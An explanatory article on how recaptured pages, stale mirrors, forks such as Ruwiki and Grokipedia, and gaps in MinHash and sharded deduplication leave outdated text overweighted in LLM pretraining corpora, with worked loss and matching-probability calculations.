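# How mirrored and near-duplicate web pages overweight outdated ideas in pretraining corpora

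## How does a web page become training data, and what counts as a copy?

Developers train a large language model to predict each next piece of text in a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of words. Most of the text in open corpora comes from the public web, and the same text is often collected more than once. Sites republish encyclopedia articles, newspapers print the same agency story, and the programs that collect web pages repeatedly revisit the same addresses.

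Other sites have had eleven years to copy a page from 2015, but only a few weeks to copy one from last month. If repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a text, outdated facts and ways of describing a subject may influence the model more than current ones, even when the corpus contains both. This hypothesis has several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### From a snapshot to a training token

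The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that captures part of the public web roughly once a month and releases each snapshot for free. The latest snapshot it lists, for October 2026, holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion captures, of which 0.7 billion came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. The remaining captures, about two thirds of the total, came from addresses it had visited before.

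A snapshot is only a sample of the web. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. This weakens the simplest version of the hypothesis, since an untouched page from 2012 is not captured again every month. But the crawler schedules each page separately, so it presumably treats the same old text at a new address as a new page.

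*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for the next steps, as carried out for a family of open language models of the same name. The developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, released the data along with the models. They began with 104 snapshots running to the end of 2024. A program extracted the readable text from each page, without the markup. Simple rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages without English text. Next, the developers removed repeated text, a process called deduplication, in three passes. The first targeted identical documents. The second targeted near-duplicates, which they found with MinHash, a method for estimating how many word sequences two documents share. The third targeted passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the corpus.

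| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Captures in 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Documents that contributed to training | 3.15 billion |

The last line of the table reflects mixing, the choice of how much of each kind of text to train on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then trained many very small models on different blends to find good proportions. They also deliberately repeated some documents, which is called upsampling. In the example they plot, the lowest-ranked 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and 76% of them came from web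 pages. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and its internal numbers are adjusted after every batch.

Old text can also enter a training corpus without any copying. The Wikipedia portion of Olmo 3's corpus dates from March 2023, while its web pages run to December 2024.

Other developers follow much the same path. *FLUX*, a 2026 paper on preparing web data, describes existing pipelines as "largely homogeneous" in core design, though they differ in their filters and classifiers. The pipeline for the model *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, applies extraction, rule-based cleaning and MinHash deduplication to Common Crawl data up to October 2025. The order of the steps does vary. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed exact duplicates before filtering, which cut the collection from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

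### Six kinds of copy

"Duplicate" covers several things that affect a corpus differently.

- An exact duplicate has the same extracted text as another document. A university page that sits at two addresses is a typical case. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, a dataset built from 26 crawls of German academic websites, name this as one source of identical texts within a single crawl, along with repeated retrieval of one address.
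- A recaptured page comes from the same address on a later visit, with its text unchanged or barely changed: a club's home page, say, with one new line about opening hours. Li and colleagues call the result "redundant crawling" and found that such small edits can be enough to slip past near-duplicate detection.
- An older version is the state of a page at an earlier date, before its content changed. The pages of Common Crawl's statistics site carry a line naming the latest snapshot. On one Common Crawl page that line reads CC-MAIN-2024-46, and on another from Common Crawl, saved about a year later, it reads CC-MAIN-2025-43. Both were right once and neither is now.
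- A mirror is a site that republishes another site's pages, often without later updates. Imagine a site that copied all of Wikipedia in 2021, put its own header and footer around the articles, and never refreshed them.
- A republished excerpt is a passage that reappears inside a different text. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) contains a sentence about 45.2 million hosts and 636 million new addresses. Vaughan (2025), in *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, reused it word for word in a mailing-list message that goes on to another dataset.
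- A paraphrase repeats the content in other words. According to Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that snapshot holds 2.19 billion pages and 379.2 TiB. A guide to web archives, Archivarix's *common crawl*, repeats the page count but turns the size into 379 terabytes, which is about 9% too low because a tebibyte is larger than a terabyte.

The categories overlap. A mirror page may be an exact duplicate of the original on the day it is copied and an older version a year later, because the original has changed and the mirror has not. Outdated mirrors like this are probably the biggest concern for the spread of outdated ideas, because they keep old content at a separate address and look like any other page to a crawler.

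Whether two captures count as identical also depends on whether one compares raw pages or extracted text. Common Crawl compares monthly snapshots by fingerprints of the captured content and finds almost no overlap, about the size of the 1% error in its estimates. Idahl and colleagues compared extracted text from a much narrower set of sites that they had crawled repeatedly, and found 32% of their unique web texts in two or more crawls. The figures are not directly comparable because the two archives differ in what they sample, but part of the gap likely comes from extraction. A rotating advertisement or a new date in the footer changes the fingerprint of the raw page, and the extractor removes such details.

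Paraphrases are the hardest copies to count, and AI has made them easy to produce. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. This estimate includes original writing as well as rewording, so it does not measure the share of paraphrases. Developers also add rewritten text on purpose. The later training stage of Olmo 3 includes 3.0 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers derived from Wikipedia, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the main mix.

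### The capture date is not the writing date

Every capture in Common Crawl has a timestamp, which gives the latest date the text could have been written. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), who trained twelve models on web text sorted by year of capture in *DATEDGPT*, point out that a page from a 2015 crawl may date from the 1990s. This did no harm for their purpose, because they wanted to keep later text out of each model, and the latest possible date is enough for that. Measuring how much old text a corpus contains requires the earliest possible date, which the timestamp does not supply.

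The date a page was written often appears on the page, but the usual pipelines do not record it. *CORTEX* (2026) lists four widely used web corpora and pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) as extracting no page metadata. The same paper notes that Resiliparse, the extraction program behind Olmo 3, does not reliably recover publication dates, and its developers ran a second extractor to get them. Estimating when a document was written is a separate research task, which *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how software handles questions about time, calls document dating. One tool in that survey estimates a page's age from outside evidence such as the first tweet that linked to it and its earliest archived copy.

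Confusing a page's crawl date with the date of its text can affect which copy survives deduplication. From each cluster of near-duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues kept the document with the most recent crawl date. Suppose a Wikipedia article is corrected in May 2024 and crawled in June, and in November the crawler captures a mirror that still carries the 2021 text. If the two texts fall into one cluster, the rule keeps the 2021 text because it was crawled later. The rule tends to favour current text when all the copies come from one live page, but not when they come from different mirrors.

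### Why copies act as weights

At every position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. Training lowers the average loss across all positions.

Common Crawl truncates very large pages, and a change in that rule makes a convenient example. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since. Suppose a corpus contains the words "the limit in MiB is" followed a times by "1" and b times by "5", with nothing else to tell the cases apart. Let p be the model's probability for "1" and 1 − p its probability for "5". The total loss and its minimum are then:

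L(p) = −a log p − b log(1 − p)

dL/dp = −a/p + b/(1 − p) = 0

p = a/(a + b)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With 80 old statements and 20 current ones, the best probability for the old limit is 0.8, which gives an average loss of 0.50 (in natural logarithms). An even split would give 0.69. A model that gave the current limit a probability of 0.8 would be the most useful to a reader, but its loss would be 1.33. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) states the same result for any number of possible next tokens, and *LLM Biases* (2026) proves it as a lemma.

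Each extra copy of a page, whether deliberate or accidental, adds one to a or to b, which has the same effect on the total as multiplying the loss on a single page. One old page and one current page give p = 1/2. Nine mirrors of the old page raise p to 10/11, or 91%. If the developers then show the current page seven times, p falls to 10/17, or 59%.

Perplexity, the standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Models have lower perplexity on text that resembles their training data, so researchers can use perplexity to estimate the age of a model's knowledge. Yan and colleagues did this with their twelve models and saw the perplexity trend reverse at each model's cutoff year. The effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a resource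 that a model predicts best, relies on the same idea.

Real models depart from this baseline. The condition "nothing else to tell the cases apart" seldom holds on actual pages. If the old statements follow "in 2023" and the current ones follow "in 2026", the contexts differ and have separate frequencies, so a model can learn both answers without mixing them. Models also generalise from related text. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, a research family of up to 12 billion parameters, with the exact counts in their training data. The two agreed almost perfectly on 20% of a sample balanced by text length and frequency. Agreement was best for boilerplate that recurs thousands of times with one fixed continuation. It was poor for strings that occur once or twice and, more surprisingly, for frequent strings with many genuine continuations.

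One might hope that models depart from the baseline in the direction of truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the correct answer held 59% of the probability at 86 million parameters, somewhat above its half share. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared, and in larger models of up to 3.08 billion parameters the correct answer held between 49% and 51%. With four consistent errors for every correct solution, the models found the false answer more likely in 90% of pairs. (One other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication, did lose some ground.)

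Outdated text resembles the consistent rule in Krestnikov's experiments more than the random errors, since pages from 2021 mostly agree about how things stood in 2021. This is only an analogy, because his main corpora were synthetic arithmetic and algebra, and he leaves open what happens when real bodies of knowledge compete.

### Outdated facts and outdated framings

The truncation limit is the simplest kind of outdated fact, like the name of a former prime minister or a legal deadline that parliament has since changed. A new answer replaced the old one on a particular date, and a short prompt can test which one a model gives. A researcher can count how often each answer appears in the corpus and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

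A framing, or way of posing a question or describing a field, can go out of date even if every sentence in the text is still true. For example, an old introduction to web search might divide the subject into hand-made directories and keyword engines. Everything it says about directories may still be true, but a reader who learns the subject from it today will get the wrong idea of how the field is organized. The frequency argument covers framings as much as facts, because the training loss applies to every token, including the ones that set up the question.

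Measuring a framing is far harder. Krestnikov's test works only when a researcher can list every wrong answer in advance, and it already fails for a single changed name in a Wikipedia paragraph. With some 2,800 possible names on the list, a model that had seen no false text gave the correct paragraph just 5.6% of the total probability across the listed versions. Nobody can list all the ways a text might introduce a whole field, so researchers have to rely on readers' judgments or on indirect signs, such as which of two dated descriptions has the lower perplexity.

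## How much of the crawled web is copied text, and how old is it?

Most attempts to count copies have started with Wikipedia. Anyone may reuse its text, and its full edit history is public, so researchers can compare a suspected copy with every past version of the original.

### Copies of Wikipedia on other sites

Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, compared all 4.2 million English articles with a 10% sample of Common Crawl, which came to 591 million pages from 1.4 million websites. Comparing every article with every page in full would have taken too long, so they worked in two steps. A hash function, which tends to give similar passages the same short code, picked out pairs of documents that had at least one code in common, and a ranking by shared distinctive words put the best candidates first. A slower program then looked for runs of three matching words,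 joined nearby runs into longer spans, and discarded short or weak matches. (They give the minimum length as 200 words, but their results include a 23-word case, so the unit may have been characters.)

One study found 1.6 million cases of reused Wikipedia text on 4,898 websites. 94% of these pages never mentioned Wikipedia. Nearly all carried advertisements, and the copied text usually made up more than 90% of the main content. Mirrors may therefore be common.

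But a "case" is a matching pair of passages, and the same results contain only about 15,000 web pages with any reuse, which works out to more than 100 cases per page. This is probably because many Wikipedia articles share wording. Articles on Polish villages, for example, follow one template, so one copied village page can match many of them. The 15,000 pages are 0.0025% of the sample, or one page in 39,000. The share is somewhat higher among pages with usable text, because the 591 million pages yielded only 187 million paragraphs, but it could still be as low as one in 12,500.

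The copies were also spread thinly, at about three pages per site. The site with the most, wikia.com, had 563. A mirror of the whole encyclopedia would have millions of pages, so most of these sites were probably not mirrors of Wikipedia, just sites with a few copied articles. (A crawler takes only part of each site, so a few large mirrors could be hiding among them.)

The detector missed some copies. Alshomary and colleagues tested it on 1,000 long articles for which a slower program had exhaustively worked out the matches. The hash step kept 73% of the true matches, and the hash and ranking together kept 66%. Correcting for the missed matches raises the count from 15,000 pages to about 23,000. The real recall is probably lower, since the test treated the slower program's detections as the truth, and that program scored only 0.64 out of 1 on a standard plagiarism benchmark. The test also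 used matches between Wikipedia articles, which don't have the menus and advertisements that surround text on ordinary web pages.

Still, the detector's low recall doesn't make it plausible that mirrors fill the web. If copied Wikipedia pages made up even 1% of the sample, there would be 5.9 million of them, and the detector would have missed 99.7%.

What a model learns depends more on the number of copies per article than on the share of the web that is copied. Scaling the 15,000 pages up from a tenth to the whole and dividing by the 66% recall gives about 227,000 copied pages for 4.2 million articles, or roughly one copy for every 18 articles. By this estimate, nine mirrors of one page, as in the previous section's worked example, would be exceptional, though a popular article could have that many while most have none.

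An earlier count found copies concentrated on far fewer sites. According to *TWikiL* (Meier, 2022), Ardi and Heidemann identified 136,000 pages copied from Wikipedia on 40 sites in 2014, and 86% of those sites copied for profit. At an average of 3,400 pages each, these sites look much more like mirrors. The total is close to the 150,000 pages estimated from the later sample before correcting for recall, but the methods differ enough that this may be a coincidence. Both counts cover only Wikipedia, so they leave out copies of news sites, software manuals and discussion forums, including the forums where AI safety researchers publish.

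### Forks and Grokipedia

A single large project can produce more copies than thousands of small sites. In June 2023, a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki, a fork (a separately edited copy) of the Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors adapt the text to Russian law.

In *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) looked up 1,925,452 Russian Wikipedia articles on Ruwiki, the fork. Ruwiki's editors had changed 1.75% of them, and 0.92% were unavailable. The other 97.33%, almost 1.9 million pages, were unchanged copies.

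Trokhymovych and colleagues counted an article as unchanged if the fork's latest revision appeared anywhere in the Russian Wikipedia's edit history. An article that Wikipedia's editors had completely rewritten since it was copied would therefore still count as unchanged, so the share of articles that match Wikipedia's current version must be lower than 97%. The data cover only May to September 2023, which gave the copies little time to become outdated. The project's founder had already announced plans to train language models on the fork.

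Grokipedia is harder to classify because a language model both copied and rewrote its articles. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of them within days and found that 56% had a footer notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia.

To compare each Grokipedia article with its Wikipedia counterpart, the researchers split the text into chunks of 250 tokens and used a small model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between embeddings was 0.90 for articles with the footer and 0.77 for the rest, where 1 is the maximum. A close paraphrase can score very high with few words in common, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that Grokipedia copied 90% of the words.

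The footer is also an imperfect guide to which articles are copied. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station has no footer, but its opening is identical to Wikipedia's, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) treat every article with the footer as a verbatim reproduction, but Triedman and Mantzarlis note that these articles display a log of the edits the model made to Wikipedia's text. Neither approach gives the share of articles that match Wikipedia word for word.

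Grokipedia launched with about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia versions of those articles received 69% of the English Wikipedia's page views that month. Hadad and colleagues estimate that, other things being equal, a Wikipedia article in the lowest band of page views had a 0.5% chance of inclusion, compared with 83% in the highest band. Copies are therefore concentrated among the most-read articles, so the average of one copy per 18 articles understates how often those articles are copied.

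Among the articles it included, Grokipedia more often left popular ones unchanged, again with other factors held constant. It more often rewrote those with many references or recent disputes between editors. This probably limits the harm from the unchanged copies a little, because undisputed articles tend to go out of date more slowly.

### Repeated captures of the same pages

Common Crawl often captures the same address more than once. To find translated web pages for *CCAligned*, El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019) pooled 68 of its snapshots from 2013 to 2020. They removed prefixes such as "https://www." from the addresses and kept one document for each address. This cut 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, so the average address had appeared 5.7 times.

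Counting pages as duplicates whenever they share a web address overstates how much text repeats, because two captures of a newspaper's home page made years apart count as duplicates even if they have no headlines in common. Idahl and colleagues instead counted texts as duplicates only if every character matched. Their 26 crawls of German academic sites, made between 2012 and 2025, yielded 786 million texts extracted from web pages, of which 111 million were distinct.

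Two of the training corpora described in the previous section went through a similar step, so the reductions can be set side by side:

| Source | What counted as the same | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Kishky and colleagues | Same address | 169.4 billion | 29.6 billion | 83% |
| Idahl and colleagues, web pages | Identical text | 786 million | 111 million | 86% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact duplicate | 184.9 billion | 41.4 billion | 78% |
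| Ettinger and colleagues, after filtering | Exact duplicate | 38.8 billion | 12.8 billion | 67% |

Some of the repeats that Idahl and colleagues removed came from within a single crawl, so not all of the repetition comes from capturing the same text again over time. The average text occurred seven times, but most distinct texts appeared in only one crawl, while 44,859 appeared in all 26. PDF files were more persistent than web pages, with 58% of their distinct texts recurring in a later crawl.

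As a web archive grows, a smaller share of each new crawl is text it doesn't already contain. In February 2013, 92.4% of the web-page tokens that Idahl and colleagues collected belonged to texts they had not seen before. By June 2025, this share had fallen to 40.5%, and for PDFs it was down to 8.3%. Changes in what the crawler covered may explain part of the fall.

For the wider web, the nearest figure comes from Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot, in which one-third of the addresses were new. The two measures are not interchangeable, since pages at known addresses can change and new addresses can hold old text. But both suggest that more than half of a typical recent crawl repeats addresses or text from earlier crawls.

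What matters for a model is how much repetition is left when training begins. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, looked for documents with identical text in ten finished corpora. Their headline percentages include every document in a group of identical texts, even the one that a careful builder would keep. Subtracting one document per group from their counts gives the surplus:

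| Corpus | Documents with an identical twin | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 66% | 35% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 26% |
| OSCAR | 38% | 34% |
| S2ORC (academic papers) | 33% | 17% |
| C4 | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are a poor guide to how much outdated text a corpus contains. The Pile includes some sources, such as Wikipedia, more than once by design. The most frequent duplicate in OSCAR is a notice telling forum visitors to register before they log in, which occurs 1.8 million times, and the second most frequent is a request to turn on JavaScript. In RedPajama, the most frequent duplicate is a nearly empty template for plant names. Only about 1% of OSCAR's documents share an address with another document in the corpus, so repeated captures of one address can explain very little of its 38% duplication rate.

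### Recaptures are more numerous, but mirrors stay wrong

Recaptures are clearly a larger source of copies in raw crawls than mirrors. In the pool that El-Kishky and colleagues assembled, 83% of documents were extra captures of an address already present. The known copies of Wikipedia, Ruwiki's 1.9 million pages and the six million articles that Grokipedia had by August 2026, would together make up less than 0.4% of a recent snapshot, even if the crawler captured all of them. Nobody seems to have counted the mirrors of other sites, but they would have to be hundreds of times more numerous than these Wikipedia copies to outnumber recaptures.

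Recaptures can favour old text without any mirrors. Suppose a crawler captures a page at a steady rate for T years, and the page's owner corrects an error c years before the end. The share of captures that still contain the error is then:

old share = 1 − c/T

If a page is captured at regular intervals for ten years and corrected one year before the end, 90% of the captures contain the outdated version. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because Common Crawl's crawler returns less often to pages that rarely change.

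After a page's owner corrects it, each later capture adds a copy of the current version, but a mirror that nobody updates keeps adding copies of the old one. Suppose a crawler captures a page once a year for ten years and the owner corrects it halfway through, leaving five old captures and five current ones. If the crawler also captures a mirror of the original version on the same schedule, and the mirror never changes, the total becomes 15 old captures and five current ones, or 75% old.

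If the corpus builder keeps only the latest capture from each address, the original contributes one current document and the mirror contributes one old one. Half of the remaining documents are then out of date, whereas none would be without the mirror. Mirrors are a small part of the raw crawl, but they could matter much more once repeated captures of the same address are removed.

Corpus builders do not always keep the latest capture of a page. El-Kishky and colleagues kept the longest, assuming that pages grow when their owners amend them and shrink when content disappears. This rule is sensible for finding translations, but it keeps the outdated version when an owner corrects a page by deleting an outdated section.

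### Why copies stop being updated

Money is probably the main reason copied pages aren't kept up to date. Alshomary and colleagues estimate that the copied pages on their 4,898 sites earned about $45,000 a month in advertising, or roughly $9 per site. The estimate is deliberately low, based on one advertisement per page and a tenth of the original article's readers. Still, copying an article once costs almost nothing, and site owners have little reason to check it against Wikipedia every week for a few dollars.

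Copies diverge even when their maintainers mean well, because the software does not link a copied passage to its source. Alshomary and colleagues found examples within Wikipedia. The articles on human tooth development and tooth eruption shared a passage about a child's first teeth, but it gave their arrival as around six months in one article and eight months in the other.

Once a fork's editors have changed an article, they can't import the newest version from Wikipedia without overwriting their changes. They have to merge the two versions by hand or leave the article as it is.

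Grokipedia was an attempt to have a language model maintain an encyclopedia, but it stopped reviewing edits in April 2026, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. More than three months later, *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, The Next Web's account of their analysis, reported that none of Grokipedia's six million articles had changed since 24 April.

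The trouble had started between March and mid-April, when two automated accounts behind 57.8% of all edit requests went silent in stages, according to PPC Land. Readers could still suggest corrections, and several pointed out that SpaceX had gone public on 12 June, but their suggestions stayed in the queue. ThePrint reports that the system had dealt with most suggestions within minutes before the halt.

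At the end of September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grokipedia was checking some pages and processing suggestions again after a freeze of up to five months.

### How long old text stays available

There is no direct evidence on how long stale mirrors stay online, and the nearest substitute is a test of original pages. On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download 10,000 web pages in their dataset from their original addresses. They succeeded for 75% of the pages from the June 2025 crawl and 19% of those from February 2013. If addresses disappear at a constant rate, the difference between those two crawls implies that about half of the remaining ones are lost every six years.

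Across all the crawls, 36% of the pages could still be downloaded, but only about 9% had text close to the archived version, and 5% matched it exactly. PDFs lasted better, with 23% of the files identical byte for byte. These figures somewhat understate survival, because some sites are still online but now block automated downloads. Mirrors run for advertising could easily have shorter lives than university pages, but a mirror that nobody updates will keep its old text for as long as someone pays for the hosting.

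Taking a page offline does little to keep it out of training data. A page that disappeared in 2016 remains in every snapshot that captured it, and developers who pool a decade of snapshots will collect it again.

Elazar and colleagues estimated how old the documents in several corpora are. For each corpus without reliable creation dates, they sampled 10,000 documents and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded each address. If the corpus had collected the document before then, they used the collection date. By this measure, documents from the five years before September 2023 dominated RedPajama and OSCAR, while other corpora had a larger share from the early 2010s or earlier.

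As a rougher clue, they also counted addresses beginning with "https", the secure protocol that most sites have adopted over the years. These made up 87.6% of OSCAR but only 62.5% of C4, compared with 95% of traffic through Google.

Both methods date the address or the site rather than the text, which is a serious weakness when dating mirrors. A home page from 2005 that its owner updated last week counts as old, while a 2012 article on a mirror that went online in 2022 counts as new.

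## Which copies does deduplication catch, and which does it miss?

Deduplication removes most of the raw repetition in a crawl, but methods differ in what counts as a copy. Old versions of a page are among the harder copies to find because later edits to the page can hide the match.

### Identical texts

The simplest method computes a hash of each document, a short code that depends on every character of the text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a program can find exact duplicates by sorting the hashes. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 in two passes. The first removed 24% of the documents by looking for duplicates within each snapshot. The second compared all the snapshots and removed another 43% of the original documents. Most of the exact duplicates were therefore spread over different snapshots, as one would expect if they were mainly recaptures of unchanged pages.

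Exact-hash deduplication misses older versions of a page because changing even one comma produces a different hash. It also misses any mirror whose header or footer remains after text extraction.

Some builders hash only part of each document. The builders of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, hashed the first 100 characters (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*). This matches an article with its corrected version if the correction comes after the opening, but misses a copy with a new headline.

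### Repeated passages

Suffix arrays find passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. In Lee and colleagues' example, the word "banana", the six suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Their starting positions, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, form the suffix array. Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, like "ana" and "anana", so a program can find repeats by joining a whole corpus into one long string, sorting its suffixes and comparing neighbours. Lee and colleagues counted any match of at least 50 tokens as a repeat.

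When two versions of a page share passages, this method deletes those passages from one version and leaves the parts that differ. An old version could therefore lose everything except its outdated sentences.

Ettinger and colleagues used a variant that reduces this problem. They deleted a whole stretch of text if it began and ended with repeats of at least 500 bytes and such repeats covered at least 80% of it. This rule would delete an outdated 150-byte sentence between two repeated 500-byte passages, because the repeats cover 87% of the stretch. But it would also delete a corrected sentence in the same place if that sentence were in the copy that the program trims.

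### MinHash and banding

Most near-duplicate removal relies on MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give a full set of settings for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They treat each document as a set of overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two sets A and B is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together, which is the Jaccard similarity:

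J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Nobody can compute J for every pair among billions of documents, so MinHash estimates it from short signatures.

1. A hash function turns every five-word sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every sequence in the two documents together has the same chance of producing the smallest number overall. The two minimums agree only if that sequence is in both documents, which has probability J.
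2. The program repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.
3. It cuts the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.

The chance that one band agrees completely is J^8. The chance that all 14 bands fail to agree is (1 − J^8)^14, so the chance of a match is:

P = 1 − (1 − J^8)^14

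Penedo and colleagues put the chance of catching a pair of pages at 56% when their Jaccard similarity is 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. Because the cutoff is gradual, some fairly similar pairs get through by chance.

### An article edited over the years

Suppose editors replace a share e of an article's words, scattered at random. A five-word sequence survives only if all five of its words do, so the surviving share is about x = (1 − e)^5. If each version has n sequences, they share xn of them, and the two versions together contain 2n − xn. The similarity is then:

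J = x / (2 − x)

The table applies this to FineWeb's settings and to two others. Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11, and Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. (The Olmo 3 pipeline works with tokens instead of words, so its column is only approximate.)

| Words changed | J | 14 bands of 8 | 26 bands of 11 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 97% | 96% | over 99.9% |
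| 1 in 20 | 0.63 | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.42 | 1% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

All three will usually miss an article with 95% of its words intact, because one changed word can change five sequences, and the combined set then includes both the old and new versions of each.

The calculation assumes that edits occur independently, that each replaces one word with another, and that few sequences occur twice in the article. Real edits tend to cluster, which makes matching easier. If one word in 20 changed and all the changes were in a single rewritten paragraph, J would be about 0.90 and a match would be almost certain. The table therefore shows close to the worst case for replacements.

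Adding text to an article also lowers J, even if every old sentence survives. When editors only add text at the end, J is roughly the old length divided by the new length. Under FineWeb's settings, an article that has grown by half has a 43% chance of matching its old version, and one that has doubled has a 5% chance. A mirror that adds 100 words of menus to a 100-word article also has about a 5% chance of matching the original, if the extractor leaves the menus in.

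Learned matching can still have trouble with texts of different lengths. *RETSim* (2023) describes a system that compares texts by vectors from a neural network, and reports that the whole-document version did worse than MinHash once one text was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other. A version that compared documents part by part did better at every length ratio.

The choice of sequence matters as much as the number of bands. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual corpora, keeps the 14 bands of eight but uses sequences of five characters. A replaced word then spoils far less of its surroundings. With five-letter words and one word in 20 changed, J rises from 0.63 to about 0.86, and the chance of a match from 30% to about 99%. (The pipeline then requires an estimated similarity above 0.8, which most such pairs would pass.)

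### Chains of versions

Two versions can be in the same cluster even if they don't match directly. Penedo and colleagues group documents transitively, so if A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, and the program keeps only one of them.

If one word in 50 of an article changes each year and the article is captured once a year, the first version has about an even chance of matching the version from two years later, but only a 2% chance of matching the one from five years later. Each version, however, has a 97% chance of matching the next. If these matches are independent, there is about an 84% chance that all five hold and link the oldest and newest versions into one cluster. Matches between versions two years apart raise that chance further.

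This only works if the intermediate versions are in the pool. If a snapshot contains a mirror from 2021 and today's original, it has no versions from between them unless other sites copied the article in those years. Keeping only the latest capture from each address before running MinHash also removes the intermediate versions.

Software that skips comparisons can also break chains of near-duplicates. Son, Kim and Lee (2025) define a bucket in *SEDD* as a group of documents whose signatures agree in one band. They point out that two widely used tools compare only the first document in each bucket with the others. If a bucket holds versions of a page from 2020, 2022 and 2024, and the 2020 version comes first, such a tool never compares the 2022 and 2024 versions in that bucket. SEDD compares every pair.

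*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes Zyphra's system, which has processed more than 30 billion documents. Within each new release of data, the system handles every band separately and keeps the first document in each matching group. If A and B both match C, and C comes last, the system removes C and keeps both A and B. Zyphra deliberately avoids chaining matches together within a release, because common boilerplate would link huge numbers of unrelated pages.

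However, chains of matches do form across batches. PUFFER keeps a document's band codes even when it removes the document for matching one in an earlier batch. A page that changes slightly between batches can therefore match its deleted previous version each time, so the corpus keeps only the first version collected.

### Copies that never meet

Deduplication misses copies that the program never compares. To save memory, Ettinger and colleagues split their 12.7 billion remaining documents into 32 shards and ran MinHash within each one, so this step could not match copies in different shards.

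Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, work out what sharding does to a group of C copies spread at random over N shards. The chance that a given copy has no other copy in its shard is:

(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

If pages are assigned at random to 32 shards, the chance that a page shares its shard with no other copy from its group is 97% for a pair, 75% for a group of ten and 4% for a group of a hundred. Deduplicating within shards therefore shrinks the largest groups but leaves most small ones intact. For one stale mirror and its original, sharding would cut the chance of a match from 97% to 3%. Olmo 3 avoids this problem for exact duplicates because its earlier hashing pass covered the whole corpus.

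One remedy is to compare the shards two at a time, as *The Nordic Pile* (2023), a corpus of Nordic languages, did for some of its data. Any two documents can then be matched, although no group of matches can include documents from more than two shards.

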